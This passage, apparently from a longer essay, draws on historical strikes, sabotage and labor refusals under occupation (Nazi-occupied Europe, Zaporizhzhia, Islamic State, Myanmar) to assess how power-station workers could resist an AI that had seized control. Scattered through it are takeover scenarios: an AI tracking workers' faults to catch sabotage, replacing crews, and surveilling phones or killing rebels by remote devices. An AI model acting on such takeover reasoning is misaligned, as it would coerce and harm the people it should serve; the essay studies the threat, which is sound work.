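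The Germans brought in their own crews. Trains ran erratically at first, but by 1 November they were running to a fixed timetable with German and confiscated Dutch locomotives. The railway museum judges that the strike had minimal military effect. The Allied attack at Arnhem failed, and the Germans held most of the north until April 1945 and the west until they surrendered in May.

The Germans made little effort to hunt down strikers. Soldiers burned the homes of two railway families in Geldermalsen, and general round-ups of men for forced labor caught some railway employees. A newspaper reported in 1948 that about 1,000 railway families had suffered greatly from reprisals, or roughly one striker in 30. In the earlier example, an operator stayed at work because an 80 percent chance of losing 10 points outweighed the expected gain of 1 point from refusing. With a one-in-30 chance, her expected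 loss falls to a third of a point, so she should refuse. The railway workers could not have known these odds when they walked out, but they had reason to hope the Germans would soon be gone.

Other people suffered more from the strike. The Germans banned shipping until mid-October, and severe cold later froze the waterways. With the railways also on strike, food could not reach the cities of the western Netherlands, and about 22,000 people died in the famine. The Germans put up posters blaming the strikers, but the museum blames the combination of the shipping ban and the frost. The strike did stop Dutch trains that could have carried food instead, though nobody knows how much the Germans would have let them carry. A power-station crew would have to consider that an AI could make a strike deadlier in the same way, by cutting off whatever people were using in place of electricity.

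### Shorter strikes

Most strikes under German occupation lasted days or weeks.

| Strike | Who stopped work | Main grievance | German reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, February 1941 | About 300,000 people, for two days | Arrests of more than 400 Jews | Shootings, arrests and executions | Persecution continued |
| Eastern Belgium, May 1941 | About 70,000 workers, for eight days | Wages | About 400 arrests | A pay rise of 8 percent |
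| Northern France, May–June 1941 | About 100,000 miners, for two weeks | Food, soap, pay and working conditions | Up to 450 arrests and many deportations; 139 deaths | Extra supplies, then a pay rise |
| Luxembourg, August–September 1942 | Thousands of workers, for a few days | Conscription into the German army | 21 executions | Conscription went ahead |
| Norway, from February 1942 | At least 8,000 teachers, for several months | Forced membership of a Nazi organization | About 1,100 arrests | Teachers kept control of what they taught |
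| Denmark, August 1943 | Workers in many provincial towns, for days at a time | Curfews and German troops | Martial law | The government stopped functioning |

In Amsterdam, the trams stopped first, so everyone in the city could see that a strike had begun. In Luxembourg, a worker named Heinrich Adam sounded the siren at a steelworks to call people out on strike, and the Germans beheaded him. Killing the person who had gone first made others less likely to go first, which matters a great deal if most people wait for others to act.

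The French miners' strike deprived Germany of about half a million tonnes of coal, roughly a week's output at prewar rates. Germany needed the coal and had no 100,000 spare miners to replace the strikers, which helps explain why it improved their supplies. It also deported hundreds of them, and the miners who received the soap and the pay rise were often not the ones the Germans had arrested.

The Danish strikes came while the Germans still hoped to keep the country quiet. In the port of Esbjerg, the Germans lifted a curfew to end a strike. During a general strike in Copenhagen the following summer, they first cut off the city's water, gas and electricity, but the strike continued for several days. The strikers returned to work after the Germans gave way again, easing the curfew and withdrawing a hated Danish auxiliary force from the streets.

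### Working badly on purpose

Much of the surviving evidence about slowdowns shows what people urged workers to do, rather than what workers did. In January 1944, the American intelligence service issued a manual of simple sabotage that advised workers to work slowly, misunderstand instructions and let tools go blunt, and office staff to hold long meetings. Nobody knows how many people followed this advice, and many people do these things without being told to.

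Alan Milward thought that French workers had held back effort on a large scale. Lynch and Guirao (2011) explain in *The implicit theory of historical change* that he separated the organized Resistance, which he considered mostly unimportant, from the passive resistance of ordinary workers. Milward partly blamed falling output per worker, especially in 1944, for Germany's failure to get more out of France. Occhino and colleagues confirmed his view that France was very valuable to Germany, but stopped short of agreeing that falling productivity would have made the occupation unsustainable.

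Their caution seems justified, because hunger and the coal shortage also lowered output per worker, and by 1944 Allied bombers were wrecking the railways. Milward may be right that many people were holding back, but we cannot determine how many from the drop in productivity.

Small acts of bad work are also hard to see in a factory's figures. Suppose 1,000 workers each make 100 parts a week, and 2 percent of the parts are normally faulty. If 50 workers spoil twice as many as usual, the total rises from 2,000 faulty parts to 2,100, or 2.1 percent. One poor delivery of steel could cause the same rise, so the 50 are fairly safe. If all 1,000 join in, 4 percent of the parts are faulty. The managers will then notice, but they may not know whom to blame, because no worker stands out from the rest.

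Workers can hide sabotage among ordinary faults only when records are poor. An AI that tracked every part could compare each worker's faults with her own past work. If a worker who usually made about 100 faulty parts a year made 200, the increase would be too large to explain by chance. To stay hidden, she would have to spoil so few parts that the AI lost very little.

### Hiding from labor service

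Far more people resisted by not showing up for work. In February 1943, the Vichy government introduced compulsory labor service, which could send young men to work in Germany for two years. Around 200,000 men evaded it. Many hid on farms, where they worked for food, and a minority joined the maquis, armed groups in the hills and forests.

Evasion grew as more people helped. The first men to hide needed luck or a relative with a farm. Later, clergy, town clerks and some policemen supplied false papers, ration cards and warnings. News from the front also made a two-year assignment in Germany look worse each month. In 1944, Germany demanded about a million more workers from France and received fewer than 100,000.

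Evasion of the labor draft in France was one of the most damaging refusals for Germany, but some of the men who evaded it still worked for Germany. Lynch and Guirao describe a quarrel between two German leaders. Fritz Sauckel wanted to move French workers to Germany, while Albert Speer wanted them to produce for Germany in France. From the autumn of 1943, Speer gave thousands of French factories a protected status that shielded their workers from the draft. A young man could therefore avoid being sent to Germany by taking a job in a plant that supplied the German army. Speer's milder method looked better because evasion had made Sauckel's so unproductive.

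In April 1943, the Germans ordered former Dutch soldiers to go and work in Germany, which set off the largest strike in Dutch history. It began the same day at a machine factory in Hengelo and spread across the country. The Germans crushed it within about a week, killing well over a hundred people, and then ordered the Dutch to hand in their radios. Many hid a second set and were still listening when the call for the railway strike came.

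### Was resistance worth what it cost?

Milward judged resistance as an investment of people and supplies that could have gone elsewhere, so it was the right choice only if it achieved more than the alternatives. He counted its social and psychological benefits too. Individuals might find resistance liberating and necessary, he wrote, but as a coordinated effort it was "seldom effective, sometimes stultifying, frequently dangerous, and almost always too costly". He made an exception for people facing annihilation, who might have no other conceivable strategy, but doubted that even their resistance would necessarily have strategic value.

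Much of the harm that resistance brought came from reprisals. Air Mail's *Resistance*, a review of Halik Kochanski's history of the subject, describes a 1942 attack on German airfields in Crete that destroyed 25 aircraft. The Germans knew that Allied soldiers had carried it out, because they had captured four of them, but they still shot 50 Cretan hostages. According to the review, most people in occupied countries thought resistance was not worth such reprisals until 1944, when an Allied victory was clearly near.

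M. R. D. Foot, a historian who had served with the French resistance, was Milward's main opponent. Foot (1976) argued that Europe owed more of its freedom to resisters than most historians had allowed. A reviewer in The Spectator (1976) complained that some of Foot's evidence was weak, including a survivor's statement about deaths he could not have counted. The French historian François Bédarida accepted that resisters alone could never have destroyed Germany's war potential, but he objected to judging them only by military results in a war that was also political and psychological.

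That objection carries less weight here, because an AI's machines run on electricity regardless of how people feel. Reviewers of Milward's book on France gave a better reply, that he measured the benefits of conquest more carefully than the costs of holding people down. Suppose a ruler depends on 1,000 kilometers of power line, and saboteurs bring down one pylon a month. If 20 people need ten days to replace it, the repair takes 200 days of work. Keeping one guard on every kilometer around the clock takes three shifts, or 3,000 people, and uses 90,000 days of work a month, but a record of sabotage would show only the broken pylon.

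A sensible ruler would not devote that much to saving one pylon a month. It would guard only the places where a break would do most harm, or make local people stand guard, as the Germans did along railways. Historians also cannot attribute the presence of every German soldier in France or Norway to the resistance, since many were there in case the Allies landed. Still, figures for damage alone understate the burden sabotage placed on the occupier.

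The strongest evidence against Milward comes from sabotage of bottlenecks, and he acknowledged two cases himself. Saboteurs disrupted tungsten mining in France and attacked the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway. Germany was short of both materials and could not easily replace them.

Workers often know better than anyone where such a bottleneck is. In July 1943, British bombers tried to destroy the Peugeot works at Sochaux, which made parts for German vehicles. Most of their bombs missed, killing more than 100 people in the town. Harry Rée, a British agent, then persuaded the Peugeot family to allow sabotage in exchange for an end to the bombing. That November, men who knew the factory blew up transformers and other hard-to-replace machines. History Today's *Resistance Movements* concludes that sabotage in France was more effective than bombing.

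Timing could have the same effect. French railwaymen and resisters cut lines in hundreds of places around the Normandy landings in June 1944, when a delay of a few days could affect the battle. The same cuts in 1941 would have been only a nuisance. Milward's conclusion holds up well for resistance in general, but a few people with inside knowledge could do far more damage than their number would suggest. They mostly needed an outside army that could take advantage of the damage.

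### Violent and nonviolent campaigns compared

Historians wrote about these cases because they were remarkable, so the cases may mislead. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) tried to avoid this by comparing 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All but a few aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They classed a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and protests.

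The opening chapter, Chenoweth's *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, counts a campaign as successful only if it achieved its full aims within a year of its peak and its own actions had a discernible effect on the result. Nonviolent campaigns were nearly twice as likely as violent ones to succeed at least partly. One in four nonviolent campaigns failed completely, and a little over one in four violent ones succeeded. Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation is that more people can join a nonviolent campaign, which makes ruling harder and may lead soldiers and officials to change sides.

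Nonviolent campaigns have a less impressive record against foreign occupation. The chapter gives them only "a slight advantage" in conflicts over territory, including those against occupiers, though a few pages later it calls them strategically superior against occupiers too. Under the strict definition, Greek resistance to the Germans does not count as a full success, because the Germans left Greece as a result of the Allied victory. A strike for bread or soap would not count as a campaign at all. The data therefore don't show how much labor people withheld from an occupier, and an AI would depend on that labor to run a power station.

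Critics have focused on failed nonviolent campaigns missing from the data. Newspapers and historians tend to notice a war whether the rebels win or lose, but a peaceful movement that collapses early may leave little trace. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 South American campaigns that he thought belonged in the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the main statistical analysis and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn its result.

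The simple comparison of success rates is harder to overturn than the results of the statistical models. If half of 100 nonviolent campaigns succeeded and a quarter of violent ones did, researchers would have to have missed 100 nonviolent failures for the two rates to be equal. But people may choose peaceful methods when a ruler is already weak, and then the difference in success rates is poor evidence about the methods. The models were supposed to correct for this, but their results are fragile.

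Dworschak also found that in three of the eight models, nonviolence had no statistically significant effect of its own. Chenoweth and Stephan had marked these results as highly significant because, as a footnote in their book explained, nonviolence and the number of participants were significant together. Testing them together makes some sense, since they argue that nonviolence works by attracting participants. Crabtree and Holbein are harsher in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026), concluding that Chenoweth and Stephan misreported some results and that the data give no clear basis for a substantial nonviolent advantage. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

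Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Waging Nonviolence (2017), describing Chenoweth's work, reports that their success rate averaged over 50 percent between 1940 and 2010 and declined markedly from 2010 to 2016. Chenoweth did not think greater brutality explained the decline, because mass killings of nonviolent movements had become less frequent. Chenoweth, who leads Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, writes on its website that authoritarianism is winning, particularly against movements for democracy.

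Activists often cite another of Chenoweth's findings, that authoritarian governments have almost always had to yield when 3.5 percent of the population joined a campaign at its peak (Harvard Magazine, *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, 2025). The Amsterdam strike involved about 3.3 percent of the Dutch population and changed nothing, while Norway's protesting teachers made up about 0.3 percent of the country's population and largely won. Under occupation, at least, a campaign's demands could matter more than its size.

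### What the successful refusals had in common

The Belgian workers, the French miners and the Norwegian teachers asked for things the Germans could concede without weakening their control. A pay rise cost little, and better-fed miners dug more coal. The strikers in Amsterdam and Luxembourg opposed the persecution of Jews and conscription into the army, and the Germans would not compromise on either. A power-station crew might win more food from an AI by striking, but would have much less chance of getting it to switch off a data center.

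Several of the successes also depended on rulers who preferred not to use all their force. The Germans wanted a quiet Denmark that kept exporting food. In Norway, they had little interest in fighting over school lessons on behalf of the local Nazi party. France could not starve the Ruhr indefinitely while it needed British and American help with its debts. The Germans could end a strike in days when they decided the issue was worth killing for.

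Outside money let people hold out for months, but it did not bring them victory. The prospect of liberation had a stronger effect than money on whether people refused at all. The Dutch railway workers struck when they thought the war was nearly over, and French evasion grew as Germany's prospects worsened. Workers might hope for both money and rescue from abroad if an AI ruled only one country, but they could expect neither if it ruled everywhere.

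The effect of refusing to work also depended on whether the ruler could replace the people who refused. Germany had its own trained railwaymen and could run Dutch trains within weeks. But it could not find another 100,000 miners for northern France, or replace Norway's teachers with Germans who spoke no Norwegian.

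## Power stations, oil fields and public services seized since 2014

The Germans could run Dutch trains with their own crews within weeks, but a licensed nuclear reactor operator needs about ten years of training. If being hard to replace protects workers from a hostile ruler, nuclear operators should be among the safest. In March 2022, Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southeastern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, while its staff were still at work. Its six reactors had supplied more than a fifth of Ukraine's electricity.

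### Signing, staying and leaving at Zaporizhzhia

For the first six months, Ukrainian staff ran the plant under Russian guard, and its electricity still went to Ukraine. "One wrong word and you would be tortured," an employee named Sergii said in an interview that RNZ (2023) published. The last working reactor stopped in September 2022, and the plant has produced no electricity since.

Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, took over as operator and wanted the staff to become its employees. According to ZMINA, a Ukrainian human rights group, the Russians at first expected people to sign contracts willingly. When nobody did, they offered large sums of money and better posts. Dmytro Pakhomov, a leading engineer, refused, and the next day his pass to the plant stopped working. Dmytro Cheban, a shift supervisor, said the Russians then began threatening workers' relatives.

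By March 2023, about 2,500 people had signed, some of them under pressure, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *We are like 21st-century slaves here* (2023). About 6,500 of the plant's workers were still in Enerhodar, the town beside it. Ukraine's state nuclear company, Energoatom, kept paying about 2,000 people who stayed at home. The occupiers were so short of staff that they also admitted 1,000 to 1,500 people who had not signed, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Occupiers lack personnel, admit to work 1,000-1,500 ZNPP employees*. The shortage gave these workers enough bargaining power to work at the plant without leaving their old employer.

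On 1 February 2024, the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant barred everyone who still worked for Energoatom. Energoatom's *The occupiers blocked access permits for all ZNPP specialists* (2024) puts the number barred at 360, while the US Department of Energy (2024) gives about 120. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, have been at the plant since September 2022. In February 2024, they learned that the Russian operator had 4,500 employees, compared with about 11,500 before the war, and the IAEA (2024) counted about 2,000 people on site each day. Some were former Energoatom staff who had taken Russian citizenship, and others came from Russia.

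Energoatom's later figures, in Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators*, allow a comparison between the licensed operators and the whole workforce in early 2026:

| | All staff | Licensed operators |
|---|---|---|
| Before the occupation | About 11,500 | 159 |
| Left | More than half | 122 (77%) |
| Refused a contract | About 2,500 (22%) | 15 (9%) |
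| Remainder | At most about 28% | 22 (14%) |

The people Russia most needed were therefore about half as likely as the rest to end up working for it. They may have found work elsewhere more easily, since Ukraine had three other working nuclear plants. Energoatom has an interest in showing that its staff stayed loyal, but the low number of operators is also embarrassing, and the company could have hidden it.

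### Why operators became targets

The operators were also in danger because they were hard to replace. *Seizing Power*, an investigation by the Ukrainian human rights organization Truth Hounds, concludes that Russian forces deliberately targeted licensed staff and others with rare skills. It documents the detention of at least 226 residents and plant employees. Captors beat and electrocuted detainees, staged mock executions and threatened their families, and some detainees signed Rosatom contracts as a result.

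At least 78 of the detainees worked at the plant, and six plant workers died under torture, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian workers turn occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant into 'resort'* (2026). Energoatom knows of 14 employees in long-term detention. Russian courts have sentenced ten of them to between five and 25 years for offenses such as espionage and sabotage.

Truth Hounds interviewed 39 survivors and witnesses, 20 of them plant staff. People who escaped are easier to interview than people who signed and stayed, so the interviews cannot show how common torture was, and the count of 78 detainees is probably too low. If all 78 had been among the 2,500 who refused contracts, Russian forces would have detained about one in 32 of them. That is close to the share of Dutch railway strikers whose families suffered badly from reprisals, but the punishment at Zaporizhzhia was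 often far worse.

According to *Russia's Rosatom complicit in war crimes, report alleges*, the Russians also forbade workers to leave, because of their expertise. Most of Zaporizhzhia's operators escaped anyway, but they had somewhere to go. An AI that controlled roads, phones and bank accounts could enforce such a ban much better.

### Safe but producing nothing

All six reactors are in cold shutdown, meaning they have stopped and their cooling water is below boiling point. The fuel still gives off heat, so pumps must keep running, but the work takes fewer people than generating electricity. This helps explain why Energoatom and the IAEA disagree about staffing. Energoatom considers 22 licensed operators far too few. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown", according to Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists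 at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026).

Russia must have found other operators. In the summer of 2025, inspectors saw at least three authorized people in each of the six control rooms, which makes 18 posts to fill around the clock. Each post takes four people working 42 hours a week, so 18 posts require 72 people, even without holidays or illness. Some newcomers came from Russian nuclear plants. According to IAEA's *Update 211* (2024), operators also trained on simulators for units other than their own, so that the plant could authorize them to work on all six.

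These replacements have kept the reactors cool, but maintenance has suffered. Because the plant lacked spare parts, staff in 2023 mostly cleaned, inspected and tested equipment and repaired defects they happened to find. IAEA inspectors concluded that there would be no comprehensive program of preventive maintenance in 2024 either. In one reactor unit, they found boric acid deposits and a leaking valve. The department that had cleaned up such leaks before the war no longer had enough staff. Only 119 of about 260 posts at the plant's training center were filled.

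The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Zaporizhzhia did more maintenance on safety systems the following year, but still less than a plant would normally do. Staff numbers were fairly stable, although the front line made recruitment difficult. The poor maintenance is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown by the workers. As in the truck factories of occupied France, a shortage of parts explains much of it, and the workers had good reason to be careful.

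The greater danger has come from the fighting. The pumps need electricity from outside, and on 25 November 2026 the plant lost its only remaining power line. It had to rely on diesel generators for the 28th time during the war, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). To save fuel, the plant turned off the heating and ran many pumps only when the water grew too warm. Eleven days later, both armies stopped fighting near the line long enough for crews to repair it, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026). A drone also killed a plant electrician on his way to work on 9 November, according to Katola's *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (2026). Rosatom blamed Ukraine, but the IAEA named no attacker.

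Despite all this, the plant had released no radiation and had never lost reactor cooling by September 2026, according to *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026). Russia has therefore kept a captured nuclear plant safe for more than four years, but it has not been able to get electricity from it for its own grid.

Refusals alone do not explain that failure. Rosatom wants to restart the reactors, and Russia's regulator has licensed two of them. But the plant lost its main source of cooling water when the Kakhovka dam collapsed in June 2023, and its power supply is unreliable. Grossi and Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, agreed in 2025 that restarting the plant during the fighting would be unwise, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*. The missing operators might become a serious obstacle only after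 Russia had solved those problems.

### What the staff would and would not do

One worker explained to Witnesses of War why he had stayed: "If I leave, and all my colleagues leave, who's going to operate this plant?" He was afraid of what outsiders might do to equipment they did not know, and he pointed out that nobody in Russia or Europe could hide from a large accident. Others stayed loyal to Ukraine and refused to sign, but kept doing the safety work until the plant blocked their passes.

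Workers at a nuclear plant can cooperate in keeping the reactor safe without cooperating in producing electricity. Fear of an accident gives them a reason to cool the fuel, but not to generate power for an enemy. If an AI took over a nuclear plant, the crew might keep the cooling pumps running but be reluctant to restart the turbines.

The distinction is less clear when people nearby need the heat or power. In June 2023, Ukraine's nuclear regulator ordered all six reactors at the Zaporizhzhia plant into cold shutdown. The following winter, the plant's Russian-run management kept one reactor hot enough to make steam, partly to heat Enerhodar, where most of the staff lived. Many of the operators who carried out that decision were therefore also helping to heat their own homes.

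### One shift at Chernobyl

Chernobyl stopped generating electricity in 2000, so its staff worked only to keep the site safe. Russian forces seized it on 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion, and Ukrainian staff regained control on 31 March, according to World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*. About 100 technical workers had started a night shift before the invasion and could not go home. They looked after the plant's spent fuel for nearly four weeks, sleeping on desks and floors.

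When the site lost outside power in March, staff took diesel from the Russian troops to keep the generators running. They played the Ukrainian national anthem in the mornings and were plainly not collaborating, but they were doing what their captors needed.

By the middle of March, the workers had stopped repairing safety equipment, partly because they were too tired. About half of the shift finally left on 20 March, and 46 colleagues volunteered to replace them. The volunteers crossed into occupied territory to work under armed guard, which shows how strongly people can feel about preventing an accident. An AI could rely on the same feeling at a hazardous plant, but it would have to give workers enough time to sleep.

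### Engineers under the Islamic State

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, knew it lacked specialists. That July its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, appealed to doctors, engineers and administrators abroad to join. The group offered good pay to people who could run oil fields and threatened to confiscate the homes of professionals who had fled.

Islamic State got enough help to sell a lot of oil. The Financial Times estimated in October 2015 that the group's fields produced between 34,000 and 40,000 barrels a day, worth about $1.5 million. But output fell sharply at some fields. Ajil, in northern Iraq, had produced 25,000 barrels a day. An engineer there told Reuters that the militants pumped much less because they feared that their primitive methods would ignite the field's gas. Pumping crude oil into tanker trucks takes less skill than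 handling gas under pressure, so the group could pump crude with whoever was available.

The war also damaged equipment and drove out foreign companies, and American air strikes later destroyed wells and trucks. Low output is therefore weak evidence of how willingly the remaining engineers worked.

The Mosul dam needed skilled workers even more urgently. It stands on rock that dissolves in water, and since the 1980s crews had pumped a cement mixture into the ground beneath it to keep it from failing. The Islamic State held the dam for about ten days in August 2014, gathering workers there and bringing in engineers to repair a power line to the city of Mosul. Kurdish and Iraqi troops then recaptured the dam, but many of the workers did not come back. In 2016 its former chief engineer, Nasrat Adamo, told The Guardian that perhaps 30 remained of the 300 who had once worked there in three shifts.

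Soon after taking Mosul, Islamic State militants used mosque loudspeakers to order public employees back to their offices, then telephoned their supervisors to make sure. Employees who worked for the Islamic State often still received their salaries from the Iraqi government. They had to collect the money outside the city, and the Islamic State took a share, reportedly as much as half in some cases.

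The Iraqi government did not want to abandon its employees, but its money was helping to keep an enemy's city running. It stopped most of these payments in the summer of 2015. Energoatom's payments had a different effect, because its employees could take the money and stay at home. Outside pay helps people refuse to work only if they are able to refuse. If the ruler can force them to work, the pay saves the ruler from paying wages. Anyone who sent money to a power-station crew under an AI would face this problem, and the AI could also take the money.

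People on opposite sides in Syria sometimes cooperated to keep shared systems working. In March 2017, American bombs wrecked the control room of the Tabqa dam on the Euphrates while the Islamic State still held it. The warring sides agreed to an emergency truce so that engineers could keep the reservoir from overflowing. They succeeded, but an American air strike killed three of the engineers as they left.

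### Myanmar's public employees

After Myanmar's army seized power in a coup on 1 February 2021, people tried to bring down the new government by refusing to work. Doctors and nurses began within days, and by opposition estimates, around 400,000 of the country's roughly one million public employees eventually joined this civil disobedience movement. Unlike a foreign occupier, the army already had officers, courts and loyal officials throughout the country.

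The strike hurt some services badly:

- Most trains stopped. The army raided railway housing in Yangon in March and drove families out, then gradually restarted some services.
- Many public hospitals closed or relied on army doctors. Striking doctors treated patients at private and charity clinics, and the army arrested some of them.
- Some electricity workers walked out, but the national grid kept running. Many households refused to pay their bills, and soldiers began accompanying the collectors.
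- The army suspended more than 125,000 schoolteachers, according to the teachers' federation, out of about 430,000.

Doctors could strike against the government without abandoning all their patients, but when a severe wave of COVID-19 arrived that summer, many people could not get a hospital bed or oxygen. Power-station crews could not soften a strike in the same way, because they could not set up a second grid for their neighbors.

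Many strikers ran out of money. In August 2021, the opposition government quickly raised 100 million kyat for them by selling 50,000 lottery tickets at 2,000 kyat each. If 400,000 strikers had normally earned 200,000 kyat a month, replacing one month's pay would have cost 80 billion kyat. The lottery raised about one eight-hundredth of that, before prizes were deducted. Some strikers returned to work, and others left the country or took jobs in areas that the army did not control.

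The army could survive without most of the strikers because much of its foreign currency came from offshore gas, and gas platforms employ few people. The French company Total operated one of the largest fields. In 2021 its chief executive, Patrick Pouyanné, defended staying, arguing that closing the field would cut off electricity in Yangon, including to hospitals, and might expose local workers to forced labor. Total left the following year, and a Thai company took over as operator. The gas kept flowing, so Total's departure did little to reduce the army's income.

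The strike, the largest walkout by public employees in any of these cases, helped start a wider revolt. By 2026 the army had lost large parts of the country to armed groups, but it still held the main cities. It staged an election in phases between December 2025 and January 2026, with the former governing party banned, and the army's allied party won. Five years after the walkout, the government the strikers had refused to serve was still in power.

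### Counting collaborators in occupied Ukraine

Court records are an imperfect measure of how many Ukrainians have collaborated. Ukraine made collaboration a separate crime in March 2022, and its courts had convicted roughly 2,000 people by late 2024. Prosecutors can most easily reach people in towns that Ukraine has retaken, so the records leave out many collaborators who still live under occupation. The number of convictions also depends on what the law counts as collaboration, and Human Rights Watch has criticized Ukraine for prosecuting people who helped keep essential services running.

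The Zaporizhzhia figures are more useful because they show what share of the workers who could have signed did so. The 2,500 who had signed Rosatom contracts by March 2023 made up about 22 percent of the plant's prewar staff, nearly a hundred times the share of the French population in the intelligence files on Nazi collaborators. The difference doesn't measure disloyalty, because the French files list people who actively helped the Germans, whereas a worker could sign a contract because someone had threatened her family, and most signers may have done nothing worse than keep their jobs.

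A count of signatures also misses people who changed their minds. An operator might sign in detention and escape a month later, or refuse for a year and then sign because her parents could not travel. A count from one month would put her in the wrong group for much of the occupation.

### How long scarce skills protect people

Scarce skills helped workers get small concessions. Rosatom admitted people who would not sign, and the Islamic State offered engineers better pay. These concessions lasted only while the ruler lacked alternatives. Rosatom could send replacements from across its industry, and once it had enough of them, it no longer had to tolerate people who refused. An AI might replace a crew faster by directing newcomers through an earpiece, but at a nuclear plant, they could make a dangerous mistake if the old crew had left something important unwritten.

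Leaving harmed the occupier more permanently than refusing to sign, because Russia could pressure an operator who stayed in Enerhodar but not one who had moved to Kyiv. At Zaporizhzhia, the most skilled workers were the most likely to leave, and many of the Mosul dam's workers never returned. If an AI ruled everywhere, workers could not leave its territory.

The danger of an accident made it harder for nuclear operators and dam engineers to leave, because they knew their absence could kill people far beyond the plant. The staff of a gas-fired station could shut it down without causing such a disaster, so fear of an accident would not keep them at work. They might still stay to avoid leaving their neighbors without heat in winter.

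## How an AI ruler would differ from an occupying army

An AI that ruled everywhere would leave its subjects no prospect of escape or rescue. By contrast, operators who escaped from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant could go to parts of Ukraine that Russia did not hold. Most people in German-occupied Europe had nowhere to go, but from 1943 they had good reason to think that the Germans would lose.

### Hope of rescue

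Resistance in Europe grew as a German defeat became more likely. In 1941, British officials knew of considerable resistance networks in only two occupied European countries, Poland and Czechoslovakia, according to an overview on doc.surf. The German Sixth Army surrendered at Stalingrad at the beginning of February 1943, and the National WWII Museum's *Stalingrad and the Growth of the Anti-Nazi Resistance* describes what followed in several countries:

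- In Turin, workers at a Fiat factory walked out on 6 March, and within two weeks the strike had spread to the railways and other factories. Italy was still Germany's ally, so these workers were defying their own dictator.
- In the Netherlands, more than 500,000 people joined the strikes of April and May, and farmers stopped delivering milk.
- In Denmark, resisters carried out 59 attacks in the whole of 1942, 24 in January 1943 and 47 in June.

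Belgium followed the same pattern. Laplasse and Steen (2005), in *Het verzet gewogen*, used a database of political attacks and sabotage to show that both increased rapidly from the turn of 1942–43.

The timing fits the idea that hope encouraged resistance, but it doesn't prove it. Danish resisters averaged about five attacks a month in 1942, and attacks had already risen to 24 in January, before the Sixth Army surrendered. People may have been responding to earlier news, since Soviet troops had surrounded that army in November. Germany also began demanding far more foreign labor in 1943, which gave Dutch and French workers another reason to refuse. Denmark helps to separate these causes, because Germany did not conscript Danes for labor, yet attacks there nearly doubled in five months. Hope probably had some effect of its own, although Danish saboteurs were also getting more explosives from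 Britain.

Outside allies also gave sabotage a purpose. For *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, Monteiro and Kocher built a database of violent events from about 160,000 file cards that French historians had compiled. Near the line between the German-occupied and Vichy zones, violent resistance was more common on the German side. Monteiro and Kocher attribute this to the railways that German troops used, most of which the Germans had kept in their own zone. They also stress how closely the resistance worked with the Allied effort to liberate France. Without an outside army ready to take advantage, cutting an AI's railway would cause only a delay.

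People who expected liberation also had to consider what would happen to collaborators afterwards. In the earlier example, refusing to work left an operator 7 points worse off on average. Suppose a plant manager faces the same choice but would lose 10 points in a postwar trial if she cooperated. If she thinks liberation is 70 percent likely, her expected loss from cooperating is also 7 points, and any news that makes liberation seem more likely should make her refuse. Under an AI that ruled everywhere, she would have no trial to fear. This difference would probably affect managers and officials more than fitters, because postwar courts seldom prosecuted people for ordinary work.

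Some people under occupation could also escape to neutral countries. In October 1943, when German police tried to arrest the Danish Jews, Danes helped more than 7,000 of them reach Sweden, and the Germans caught 485, according to the National Museum of Denmark. Hiding that many people in Denmark until the end of the war would have been much harder.

People without hope do not always obey. Jewish fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto attacked the SS in January 1943, during a deportation to the Treblinka extermination camp, and again that spring. The National WWII Museum notes that they did not need good news from elsewhere to resolve to fight, because the survival of their people was at stake. Hope can also make people patient. A railwayman who expects Allied troops next month has good reason to keep quiet until then, but a power-station crew under a hostile AI gains nothing by waiting if no rescuers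 are coming and the crew will eventually be replaced.

If no rescue is coming, people are more likely to comply while they believe that obedient workers will live, and less likely once they stop believing it. Most people in occupied Western Europe believed throughout the war that obedience would keep them alive. That belief would be weaker under an openly hostile AI, but many people would want to hold on to it.

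A rival AI might take the place of an outside ally. Shulman told Patel that several AI factions could struggle for power if they were bad at coordinating. Workers could then help one faction against another, but they might be choosing between two hostile rulers.

### Watching everyone

Patel objected to Shulman that the Taliban and the Vietcong had outlasted much better armed American forces. Shulman replied that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position but could not easily suppress local, person-to-person violence, because they were under ethical, legal and reputational constraints. He expects an AI to be overwhelmingly strong at suppressing such violence, because it would have enough capacity to go through the recordings from every phone.

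Shulman also described a more extreme possibility, from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. People would have to carry a device containing poison or an explosive, which the AI could trigger remotely. The AI would detect any rebellion immediately and kill the rebels. Satellites and other sensors would find anyone without a device.

His argument assumes that the government has already surrendered and that the AI controls the sky. If so, he is probably right about armed rebellion. Wartime resistance relied on activities the Germans could not watch, such as couriers cycling around the Netherlands with the railway strikers' wages. Even so, informers did terrible damage to the Dutch resistance, and an AI listening through phones would learn far more than they did.

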